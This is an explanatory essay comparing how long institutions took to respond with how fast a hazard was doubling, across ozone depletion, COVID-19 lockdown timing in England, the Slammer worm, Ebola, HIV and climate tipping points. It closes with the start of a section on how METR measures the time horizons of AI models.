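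Later work also considered damage to plants. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young et al., 2021) estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. The resulting carbon dioxide would have warmed the world by another 0.5 to 1 °C. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. *Greenhouse Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons and Other Trace Gases* (Hansen, Lacis and Prather, 1989) calculated that they accounted for about a quarter of the yearly increase in human greenhouse forcing at the time.

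### How much of the time left did the delay use?

In the simulation, ozone in the tropics began to collapse 78 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The institutional response lag of 14.5 years was less than a fifth of that time.

The 78 years depend on growth of 3% a year, but output before 1974 had been growing four times as fast. By a rough calculation, 3% growth from 1974 would make the stock of CFCs in the air nearly 30 times its 1974 size by 2052, which is about five doublings. At the earlier growth rate, five doublings take about 28 years, so the stock would have reached that size by about 2002. Output would have had to pass 20 million tonnes a year, which is probably more than customers would have bought.

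Even in that extreme case, the treaty would have met the headroom condition. The lag would have used two and a half of the five doublings, and a seven-year phase-out would have used about half a doubling more. The ozone layer would have survived, but in a considerably worse state, because the stock would have peaked at eight times its 1974 size. At 3% growth, the stock would not have reached that size until about 2012.

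Waiting for proof in the tropics would have been disastrous, because the proof would have arrived in the 2050s along with the collapse. Even if all emissions had stopped then, the stock of CFCs would have taken about 140 years (for CFC-11) to 270 years (for CFC-12) to fall from thirty times to twice its 1974 size, about its level in the late 1980s. Faster circulation would have shortened this somewhat.

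### What another five or ten years would have cost

Each year of delay put back recovery by several years. In the late 1980s, one more year of CFC-11 emissions added about 6% to the stock in the air, and nature needed about three years to remove that much. For CFC-12, a year's emissions added about 4.5%, which took four and a half years to clear. In general,

recovery time lost per year of delay = lifetime of the gas ÷ stock in years of emissions

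The table assumes that emissions would have stayed at their late-1980s level during the delay and then stopped at once.

| Further delay | CFC-11 returns to a given level later by | CFC-12 returns to a given level later by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | about 14 years | about 21 years |
| 10 years | about 26 years | about 39 years |

The ozone layer as a whole would have needed less extra time to recover than this, because some of the chlorine came from solvents that disappear within a few years. But emissions would probably have grown during the delay. A five-year delay might have pushed recovery over Antarctica from the 2060s into the 2080s, and a ten-year delay into the 2090s or later. Neither would have brought the world close to the tropical collapse.

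### When will the ozone layer recover?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due at the end of 2026.

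By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. But the ozone hole still averaged 25 million square kilometres that season, the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century. The hole would have been even larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 levels.

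Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

### Did anyone know there was time?

The delay was not tolerable for many individuals, even if it looks tolerable when the harm considered is a worldwide collapse of ozone. Ozone re-forms once the chlorine has gone, but deaths from skin cancer are irreversible. In *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*, Slaper and colleagues (1996) expected skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe to peak almost 10% higher than they would have been without ozone depletion, even with the tightened limits of 1992. They expected the peak around 2060, sixty years after the ozone minimum, because skin cancer develops slowly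 from exposure over a lifetime. Earlier limits would have prevented some of those cases.

The Antarctic hole also appeared much sooner than the simulated collapse. By 1980, when springtime ozone over Antarctica was already starting to fall, the stock of CFCs had grown by only about half since 1974. A treaty would have had to stop that growth within about six years of the 1974 warning to keep the stock below its 1980 level.

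Nobody could have set such a deadline in 1974, because nobody had predicted the ozone hole. Crutzen's lecture *The stratospheric ozone hole* (1997) ranked its discovery among the greatest surprises in the history of atmospheric science. The models of the time left out the reactions on cloud particles that caused the hole. The same reactions later produced the tropical collapse in the simulation.

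Official forecasts of ozone loss became more reassuring in the early 1980s. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the world's ozone. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. That year, springtime ozone above the British station at Halley Bay in Antarctica was more than a third below its 1960s level, but Farman's team had not yet published the measurements. Anyone using the 1984 forecast to decide how long the world could wait would have concluded that there was plenty of time.

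The treaty's success was just as hard to foresee. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that the Protocol had worked better than he expected. People therefore learned only afterwards that the delay had been tolerable, from a model that included chemistry discovered because of the hole.

Crutzen gave a reason to think that luck was part of why the world had decades to respond. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine, by a factor of 45 in a figure that Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) attributes to him. According to the article, the chemical company DuPont could apparently have used either element, and with bromine the ozone hole might have spanned the globe by the 1970s.

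The figures above give a similar date. A factor of 45 equals about five and a half doublings, and the stock of CFCs in 1974 was only about five doublings below the level of the tropical collapse. If bromine gases had sold as well as CFCs, their stock would have passed the equivalent level in about 1971, or perhaps a few years later, because many of them break down sooner than CFCs. James Lovelock published the first measurements of a CFC in the open air in 1971, and Molina and Rowland did not publish their warning until 1974.

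## Why did a single week matter for COVID-19?

In early March 2020, COVID-19 cases in much of Europe doubled about two and a half times in a week. A government that delayed a decision by a week allowed as many doublings as CFCs would have gone through in fourteen years of ozone diplomacy, had they kept growing at their 1974 rate.

### A three-day doubling time

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, measured how fast cases grew before governments restricted contact between people. For every European country with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March 2020, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of daily confirmed cases over nine days, starting once the country had recorded 20 cases. The slopes gave doubling times of 2.2 to 4.3 days, with an average just under three. A second method, which let the growth rate change from day to day, gave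 initial doubling times of 2 to 3.5 days in the five largest outbreaks.

Countries were missing most of their infections at the time, but this had less effect on estimates of how fast infections were growing. If a country consistently finds one infection in ten, its count is ten times too low but doubles just as often. Growth would look too fast if testing was expanding quickly, so Pellis and colleagues also checked the number of occupied hospital and intensive-care beds in Italy, which depends less on testing. It was growing at a similar rate.

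### Nine days before anything shows

Someone who caught the virus the day before a lockdown took about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital. From 13 March the British government told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. Pellis and colleagues estimated the delay between infection and detection at nine days or more everywhere they looked except Singapore. With cases doubling every three days, confirmed cases could grow eightfold before anyone could see whether a measure had worked. Britain's confirmed cases grew by roughly that much in the nine days after 13 March. Italian cases kept growing at their earlier rate for about nine days after the country closed its schools.

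A delay of three doublings is about twice as long as the delay at which it becomes impossible to control a hazard by reacting to the latest report. When a government tries a mild measure, waits for the figures and then tightens it, each attempt takes three doublings. Pellis and colleagues describe one European country after another doing this.

Part of the delay was a choice, because Britain tested people in hospital instead of at their first symptom. Testing at the first symptom could have saved up to five days, in which cases grow about threefold. Doubling the number of hospital beds would have taken an enormous effort and gained only three days.

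Calendar dates are a poor guide to who acted early. Italy locked down on 9 March 2020, when it had recorded 7,375 cases. India locked down fifteen days later but with 434 recorded cases, about four doublings earlier in its outbreak. The true gap may have been smaller or larger, because the two countries did not test equally.

### Growth rate or reproduction number?

Politicians and journalists in 2020 talked mostly about the reproduction number. Pellis and colleagues argue that it is a poor guide to timing because it measures how many people each case infects but not how soon. If everyone who hears a rumour tells two others, the rumour has a reproduction number of two whether they pass it on within the hour or at a monthly meeting, but it spreads much faster in the first case.

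An influential early estimate from China combined a reproduction number of 2.2 with a doubling time of 7.4 days. Pellis and colleagues show that the same reproduction number fits an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days, if people pass the virus on sooner after catching it. In two weeks, the slower epidemic grows nearly fourfold and the faster one sixteenfold. Conversely, a doubling time of 2.8 days was compatible with a reproduction number between 2 and 5, depending largely on how often people infected others before they had symptoms.

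The doubling time and the delay before a measure affects admissions can be worked out fairly directly from case counts and patient records, and together they give a deadline. If a sixteenth of a country's intensive-care beds are full and the number of patients doubles every three days, the beds run out in 12 days. If a measure takes nine days to affect admissions, the government has three days to decide.

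The reproduction number determines how much transmission a measure has to prevent. At a reproduction number of four, three-quarters of infections have to be prevented. Whether a particular measure can do this also depends on when people spread the virus. Self-isolation could achieve that reduction if people spread the virus only after symptoms appear, but it could fail even at a reproduction number of two if they spread it mostly beforehand.

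### The British doubling-time error

British planners initially assumed a slower epidemic. On 4 March 2020 the secretariat of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, circulated a table of assumptions, *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA 2019 Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020). It gave a doubling time of 4.6 days. According to Pellis and colleagues, the SAGE consensus later that month was around 5 to 6 days, in line with estimates from China in the leading journals.

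The harm from this error depends on the response lag. On 20 March 2020, *Consensus view on Covid-19*, a paper by SAGE's modelling subgroup SPI-M-O, estimated that any new measure would take two to three weeks to affect admissions to intensive care.

| Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Growth in 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 5-fold | 11-fold |
| 5 days | 7-fold | 18-fold |
| 4.6 days | 8-fold | 24-fold |
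| 3 days | 25-fold | 128-fold |

A health service that prepared for seven times as many patients would have faced 25 times as many.

According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), SAGE's advisers realised on 13 March that their data were five to seven days old, and that Britain had more cases and was probably further along the curve than they had thought. But they still believed that Britain was on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory". They had corrected their estimate of the epidemic's size but not its growth rate, and with the wrong growth rate, the corrected size would also be wrong. If cases double every five days, figures that are five to seven days old understate the epidemic by a factor of 2 to 2.6. If cases double every three days, the factor is 3 to 5.

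James Annan, a climate scientist who ran his own epidemic models, works through a similar example in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023). Suppose infections take 12 days to appear in the reports, and today's report shows 100 cases. With a three-day doubling time, there are now 1,600. With a five-day doubling time, there are about 500, and it will take another eight days to reach 1,600. Anyone who switches from the second estimate to the first therefore has eight fewer days to prepare than they thought.

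The planned measures may also be too weak. Cutting contacts to 40% of normal lowers a reproduction number of 2.4 to 0.96, just enough to shrink the epidemic. If cases double every three days, Annan considers a reproduction number of 3.2 plausible, and the same cut lowers that only to 1.28, so cases keep growing. In mid-March, Annan's forecasts for the two doubling times were indistinguishable on an ordinary graph.

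Accounts differ on when the advisers learned that cases were doubling every three days. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in 2020 that the modellers had seen the three-day figure in the middle of March, "instead of six or seven days", and that SAGE had then asked for the remaining measures as soon as possible. Pellis and colleagues date the change to 20 March, when they and a team at Public Health England each presented a three-day estimate to the modelling subgroup. In its paper of that day, the subgroup put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at 3 to 5 days and warned that London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted at once. The government closed pubs and restaurants that day and announced a lockdown on 23 March. If the middle of March means the 16th,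 the two accounts are four days apart, and cases that double every three days grow about two and a half times in four days.

Pellis and colleagues also sent their results to a journal, hoping to warn other countries. The review took a month, long enough for an unchecked epidemic to double ten times, and the journal rejected the paper as not novel enough.

### What would a week earlier have saved?

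The best-known estimate comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48%.

The figure is based on *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The team, mostly at Imperial College London, modelled transmission in the community, hospitals and care homes. They fitted the model separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys. They then reran the model with different lockdown dates.

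| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Delaying the lockdown another week would have caused about 84,000 more deaths, more than three times as many as an earlier lockdown would have prevented. Keeping the restrictions for two more weeks would have prevented far fewer deaths, about 8,300 by early December, because infections were falling by the end of the lockdown instead of growing exponentially.

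Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used a much simpler method in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They estimated the daily growth of confirmed cases in England in three periods: before any social distancing, under the voluntary measures of mid-March and under lockdown. They then recalculated cases and deaths as if both sets of measures had started a week earlier. Cases up to 1 June would have been 74% lower, and total deaths about 34,000 lower. Starting the measures two weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 93%.

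In a simulation of the United States, acting one week earlier prevented 54% of the deaths reported by 3 May 2020, and acting two weeks earlier prevented 89%. The simulation covered more than 3,000 counties, linked by commuting and other travel, and represented earlier action by shifting the whole sequence of estimated transmission rates to earlier dates. A Johns Hopkins review, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, criticizes the simulation for lumping all the control measures together and for applying mainly to densely populated areas.

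### Why half and not four-fifths?

If cases double every three days, they multiply by 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week. Acting a week earlier should therefore have prevented about 80% of deaths, but the inquiry's figure is 48%. A 48% reduction would correspond to cases doubling about every seven and a half days.

An obvious explanation is that people were already keeping their distance when the lockdown began. Arnold and colleagues found that growth in confirmed cases slowed from about 21% a day (a doubling time of 3.6 days) before 20–23 March to about 6% a day (a doubling time of 12 days) afterwards, until the lockdown showed up in the figures in early April. Casella's estimated doubling times of 4.3 to 5.8 days fall in between and imply that locking down a week earlier would have brought a reduction of 57% to 68%.

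If the voluntary measures had started when they did and only the lockdown had come a week earlier, England would have avoided a week of 6% daily growth. By a rough calculation, the peak would have been about a third lower. The inquiry's 48% estimate would then look reasonable, even a little high.

But the model behind the 48% figure moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College, who had given evidence on the modelling, confirmed this to the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, which wrote to the inquiry in February 2026, according to its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. In the modelled scenario, England began social distancing on about 9 March and locked down on about 16 March. This removes a week of growth from before 16 March, so slower growth after that date cannot explain the gap.

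| What happens a week earlier | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Any measure that interrupts three-day doubling | 80% |
| Voluntary measures and lockdown (Arnold and colleagues) | 74% of cases |
| Voluntary measures and lockdown (Knock and colleagues) | 48% of deaths |
| Lockdown only, at the growth rates of Arnold and colleagues | peak about a third lower |

Care homes probably account for much of the difference. They had about 28% of COVID-19 deaths in England by August 2020, and Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising after the lockdown had reduced transmission everywhere else. If an earlier lockdown had reduced deaths outside care homes by 74% but saved nobody inside them, total deaths would have fallen by 53%, close to the inquiry's figure. In practice it would have saved some people in care homes too, because fewer infections outside would have meant fewer outbreaks inside.

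Some of the rest may be because people changed their behaviour before the official dates. Growth in confirmed cases began to slow on 20–23 March. Since infections took at least nine days to show up, people must have started infecting fewer others by about 11–14 March, before the measures of the 16th. Advice to self-isolate with symptoms dates from those days, and news from Italy may have frightened some people. If so, the epidemic was already growing more slowly in the week that an earlier response would have removed than in the week before.

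The American figures show the same pattern. Imposing the measures one week earlier reduces deaths by a factor of about 2.2, a little over one doubling. Imposing them two weeks earlier reduces deaths by a further factor of about four, which is two doublings and close to what unchecked growth would give. The one-week shift covers 8–15 March, when many Americans may already have been changing their habits.

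Knock and colleagues also give a wide interval for the British estimate, from 21% to 67% fewer deaths. The whole interval is below 80%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but "about half" is a loose description of the evidence.

### Did the orders matter, or did people act by themselves?

Critics of these estimates object that people change their behaviour without an order. *Asynchrony Between Individual and Government Actions Accounts for Disproportionate Impact of COVID-19* (University of Washington, 2020) summarises phone-mobility data from 1,124 US counties, where people began distancing a median of 12 days before their state's stay-at-home order. Using the date of the order as the starting point captured only 55% of the effect of distancing.

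The effect of a stay-at-home order is hard to separate in retrospect from the effect of people moving around less. Estimates for 882 US counties, based on the course of local deaths, suggest that issuing the orders ten days earlier would have prevented about 15,700 deaths by 20 April 2020. Shifting the drop in movement ten days earlier instead of the orders gives almost the same estimate, about 15,550.

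Simple comparisons between places are no better. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* compares US counties that issued orders or closed businesses before infections first doubled within a day with those that did so later. The late counties had peak death rates more than two and a half times as high. But the 311 counties that never issued an order had very few deaths, mostly because they were in thinly populated states such as Wyoming and the Dakotas. Similar differences between the early and late counties could explain part of the gap in their death rates.

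*Estimating time-dependent contact* simulates starting each of three lockdowns on the island of Ireland a week or two earlier. In most cases this clearly reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect, and people had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

Voluntary change therefore reduces how much an order adds, but the week still matters because the epidemic would have been smaller if people had kept apart earlier, whatever the reason. The simulations assume that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they did a week later, but they might not have, with fewer deaths in the news.

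### Later waves and the costs of lockdown

An earlier lockdown would have left fewer people immune, and Knock and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the second wave larger. Their figures suggest the risk was real. During England's second lockdown, in November 2020, each case infected 0.88 others on average. Without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, each case would have infected 1.05 others at the same level of contact, and infections would have kept rising.

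Knock and colleagues reply that the government could have brought the autumn restrictions forward as well. Postponing an infection also had value in itself. The share of infected people who died fell from about 1.0% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% by its end, partly because doctors had learned to treat the disease better. Vaccination then began in December.

None of these estimates includes the harms of lockdown. The inquiry found that lockdowns had brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed treatment for other illnesses and worsened inequality, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Acting earlier might have reduced these harms by shortening the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues calculate that with measures a week earlier, England would have reached the daily case numbers of 1 June after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.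 Hallett said that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the voluntary restrictions had come sooner, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, complained that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (GB News, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the executive summary overstated the certainty by saying that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, agreed that the word was "too definitive" (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). He stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week late, because it rested on the evidence as a whole and not on one model.

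Delaying a drastic measure can be reasonable. If people will tolerate it only once and briefly, using it too early wastes it, and waiting may reveal a better option. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* examines when to use such a measure, but cautions against assuming too readily that people won't tolerate it for long. Their tolerance depends on how deadly the disease is, which nobody knew in early 2020. An epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 also leaves "effectively no time to learn" until other measures have slowed it down.

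## Does the measure hold for hazards other than these two?

Ozone depletion and COVID-19 suit the argument about delay well because one grew slowly and the other quickly. The four hazards below have doubling times from seconds to decades, and the ratio explains some much better than others. All four are famous, so they provide little evidence about the many hazards that fade before anyone has to respond.

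| Hazard | Doubling time | Response lag | Lag ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer computer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | About an hour, to the first widespread blocking | Over 400 | It infected nearly every vulnerable computer |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 16 to 30 days | 138 days, to the emergency declaration | 5 to 9 | It ended after 11,323 deaths |
| HIV in the United States, 1980s | From about 3 months to a year | 4 years, to a blood test | 6 or more | It became a lasting epidemic |
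| Global warming | Roughly 50 years | 30 years at best, to net zero emissions | 0.6 | Undecided |

### Slammer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Early on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated, from traffic the worm sent to monitored parts of the internet, that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all.

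At its initial speed, the Slammer worm would have spread from one computer to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 18 seconds. It took somewhat longer because its own traffic clogged the network. A technician who noticed it at 1,000 computers would have had less than a minute to stop it. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks but was far too late to limit the spread.

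Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in July 2002, six months before the attack, and installing it could have worked as a defence. The flaw wasn't growing during those months, so it had no doubling time and the lag ratio gave no reason to hurry. Owners had no way of knowing how long they had to install the patch.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive code, but it still disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the emergency-call terminals of Bellevue, Washington. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports these disruptions and concludes that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

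### How fast must an automatic defence be?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two defences against a worm modelled on Code Red, which spread in 2001. An address blacklist blocks each infected computer once someone has identified it. A content filter detects the worm's code and blocks every copy. The blacklist had to react within 20 minutes to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after a day, while the filter could take two hours.

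The difference fits the earlier distinction between steering by old reports and acting once. The simulated worm searched for targets at a rate that implies a doubling time of about 14 minutes, so the blacklist's 20-minute limit is 1.44 doubling times. The park wardens with their old rabbit counts faced the same limit because the same equation applies. Infected computers produce new infections in proportion to their number, and the blacklist blocks each computer after a fixed delay. If a computer infects more than one other before it is blocked, the worm keeps growing. The filter could wait nearly nine doublings because it only had to act before the worm used up its headroom.

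If every computer had the filter, it would have two minutes to stop a worm that made 1,000 infection attempts a second, which would double about as fast as Slammer. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, which left 0.3% of routes open. A worm making 100 attempts a second then infected 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly the filter reacted. The lag ratio cannot show this kind of failure because it assumes that the response works once it arrives.

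Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to slow worms by limiting how often a computer can contact new addresses. If every computer used the limit, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. Slammer would then have doubled every 85 seconds, which is still 42 times an hour, so the limit would have helped an automatic defence but not a human one.

### Ebola

Ebola spread slowly enough for officials to meet and still affect the outcome. The first cases occurred in Guinea in December 2013. The World Health Organization (WHO) received official notice on 23 March 2014 and declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (WHO Ebola Response Team, 2014) estimated doubling times of 15.7 days in Guinea, 23.6 in Liberia and 30.2 in Sierra Leone. At those rates, cases would double 8.8, 5.8 and 4.6 times in 138 days.

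These doubling times come from August and early September, so applying them to the spring is a rough approximation. As a check, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, lists 49 reported cases on 22 March and 3,685 on 31 August. That is one doubling every 26 days on average, or a little over five doublings during WHO's delay.

The full response lag was longer because the declaration did not itself treat or isolate anyone. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO set up to review its own performance, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. It also noted that WHO could declare only a full emergency or none, and suggested an intermediate alert that would bring in other countries sooner.

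Meltzer and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), modelled the effect of further delay. New cases would peak at 1,335 a day if the effort to get 70% of patients into treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 a day if it began a month later. Cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone together were doubling about every 20 days, so the basic formula predicts growth by a factor of 2^(30/20), or 2.8, in a month. In the model, the month's delay raised the peak by a factor of 3.1. The formula therefore approximates the model well, but the agreement is weak evidence about the real epidemic because the model also assumes exponential growth.

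*Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, by Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues, estimates that extra treatment beds prevented 56,600 cases there by February 2015, and would have prevented 12,500 more if they had opened four weeks earlier. Sierra Leone reported 14,124 cases in total, so those four weeks clearly mattered, although the model also counts unreported cases. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the estimate assumes that 60% of cases were reported. If only 40% were, the beds prevented about 29,200 cases, and if 80% were, they prevented 148,000.

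### Why Ebola fell short of the forecasts

The CDC model projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The two countries eventually reported about 24,800, according to figures in *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*. The projection was too high by a factor of 22, or about four and a half doublings.

This is partly because conditions changed. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the projections helped persuade US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. When a forecast prompts a response, it shouldn't come true if the response works. But *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* points out that the epidemic slowed sooner than expected while most people could still catch the virus.

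Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015), in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, found that many local outbreaks never grew exponentially for long. Total cases in a district often grew roughly with the square of time. Under that pattern, a six-week-old outbreak takes two and a half weeks to double, and a twelve-week-old outbreak takes five. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic started, growth began to slow before any organised response.

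Ebola spreads mainly to people who care for the sick or touch the dead. Relatives and neighbours share many of the same contacts, so someone newly infected often meets people who already have the virus. National totals still looked exponential for months because the virus reached a new district every 10 to 13 days. Chowell and colleagues recommend using exponential forecasts of Ebola for only one or two months ahead, but the emergency declaration alone took four and a half months.

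### HIV

The spread of HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, also slowed, but most of its early growth went undetected. In June 1981 American health officials reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles. Blood banks could test for the virus from 1985, and treatment that kept most patients alive arrived in 1996. Counting from the 1981 report, the response lag is four years for blood screening and fifteen for effective treatment.

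Chowell and colleagues note that total US AIDS cases in the 1980s grew with the cube of time, whereas most modellers had expected exponential growth. If the curve starts in mid-1981, cases took about three months to double in mid-1982 and about a year in mid-1985. Between those dates they grew 64-fold, or six doublings. Applying the 1985 doubling time to the same three years would give only three doublings.

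Even six is misleading, because the count starts with the first reports of illness. The virus had probably been in the United States since about 1970, and without treatment it takes around ten years on average to cause AIDS. Blood samples that researchers had stored since 1978, three years before the first report, later tested positive. Nobody could use this evidence until they knew there was a virus to look for.

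Illness understates infection by a factor that depends on the same kind of ratio:

people infected ÷ people who have fallen ill = 2^(time from infection to illness ÷ doubling time)

If infections double every two years and illness follows ten years after infection, 32 people have caught the virus for each one who has become ill. Some people fall ill much sooner than average, so the true ratio would be smaller. For Ebola, which takes 11.4 days on average to cause symptoms, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.7 at the doubling times above.

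Even a perfect response to the first report would therefore have come too late for everyone infected during the previous decade. The response lag leaves out that decade, so the loss appears only as reduced headroom. Nobody in 1981 could have calculated the headroom without knowing how many people carried the virus.

### Climate tipping points

Global warming has the lowest lag ratio in the table. In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world was about 1 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times and warming by about 0.2 °C a decade. At that rate, the 1 °C would take about 50 years to double. Reaching net zero emissions in 30 years therefore gives a lag ratio of 0.6. Lenton and colleagues, using their emergency formula, warned that the time left to prevent some tipping points might already be close to zero, even though a ratio of 0.6 suggests there is time to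 respond.

Crossing a threshold may not cause lasting change, however. When a power cut lets the air in a full freezer warm above zero, the food stays frozen for many hours, so nothing is lost if the power returns overnight. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, argue that parts of the climate can similarly pass a threshold without tipping if they return quickly enough compared with their own speed of change.

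The simplest equation for a tipping point shows why:

speed of change = (h + x²) ÷ τ

Here x is the state of the system, h is how far the warming exceeds the threshold, and τ is the system's timescale. When h is negative, x can rest at a value where h and x² cancel. When h is positive, no such value exists, and x grows without bound. But if h is small, x grows very slowly near x = 0. If the warming falls back below the threshold in time, the resting point reappears and x returns to it.

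If h rises and falls along a smooth arch (a parabola), the system escapes as long as

peak overshoot × (time above threshold)² < 4τ²

An overshoot a quarter as high can last twice as long, and a system that reacts ten times more slowly can withstand the same overshoot for ten times as long. Ritchie and colleagues tested these relationships on simple models in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. Slow systems, such as ice sheets and the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, could withstand longer overshoots than fast ones such as the Amazon rainforest.

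The outcome here depends on how the time spent above the threshold compares with the system's own timescale, not on the hazard's doubling time. The finding gives some reason to keep acting after a threshold has passed, but it allows less delay than it might seem to. Net zero emissions would roughly stop the warming without reversing it, so getting back below the threshold would also require removing carbon dioxide from the air. The response lag therefore lasts well beyond net zero. Ritchie and colleagues also chose the thresholds in their models, whereas nobody knows exactly where the real ones are. An ice sheet that is about to recover and one that is about to collapse may look much the same for decades.

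### What the ratio can predict

The lag ratio is most useful for estimating the harm from a further short delay while growth is steady, such as another month's delay in responding to Ebola. It also shows what kind of response is possible. Slammer doubled over 400 times an hour, too fast for any reorganisation of the people on duty to have stopped it. Ebola cases doubled once every few weeks, so faster decisions could have prevented thousands of them.

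The measure is a poor guide to total harm. The ratios for Ebola and HIV overlap, but the Ebola epidemic ended in about two years, while AIDS has killed more than 40 million people worldwide. Ebola patients usually infected others only once they were visibly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them, whereas people with HIV could pass it on for years while feeling well.

The direction of the error depends on the hazard. Hidden growth makes the ratio too reassuring, because much of the headroom has gone before measurement of the lag begins. Growth that slows by itself makes the ratio too alarming, as with the Ebola forecasts. When the threshold is unknown, any ratio can look safe or hopeless, depending on where people assume the threshold is.

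Institutions can check for some of these errors. Chowell and colleagues could see from about six weeks of local data that Ebola's spread was slowing, because the curve bent on a logarithmic graph instead of staying straight. Testing a random sample of healthy people can reveal hidden infections, but only once a test exists, and HIV had none until 1985. More measurements of warming would not locate a tipping point, since they show only how fast the world is approaching it.

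## How fast is AI growing, and is that the speed of the hazard?

The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, but nobody has measured how fast the danger from AI grows. The danger may grow more slowly if harm depends on how widely people use AI. If a single system inside a laboratory could do irreversible harm, the time left to prevent it matters more than any doubling time.

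### How METR measures a time horizon

A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour measures the task's difficulty, but the model may need only a few minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, takes a person seconds. Another, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes about an hour. The longest take a working day or more. Skilled people made over 800 timed attempts, and the researchers tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks.

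For each model, the team fitted a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. It has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)

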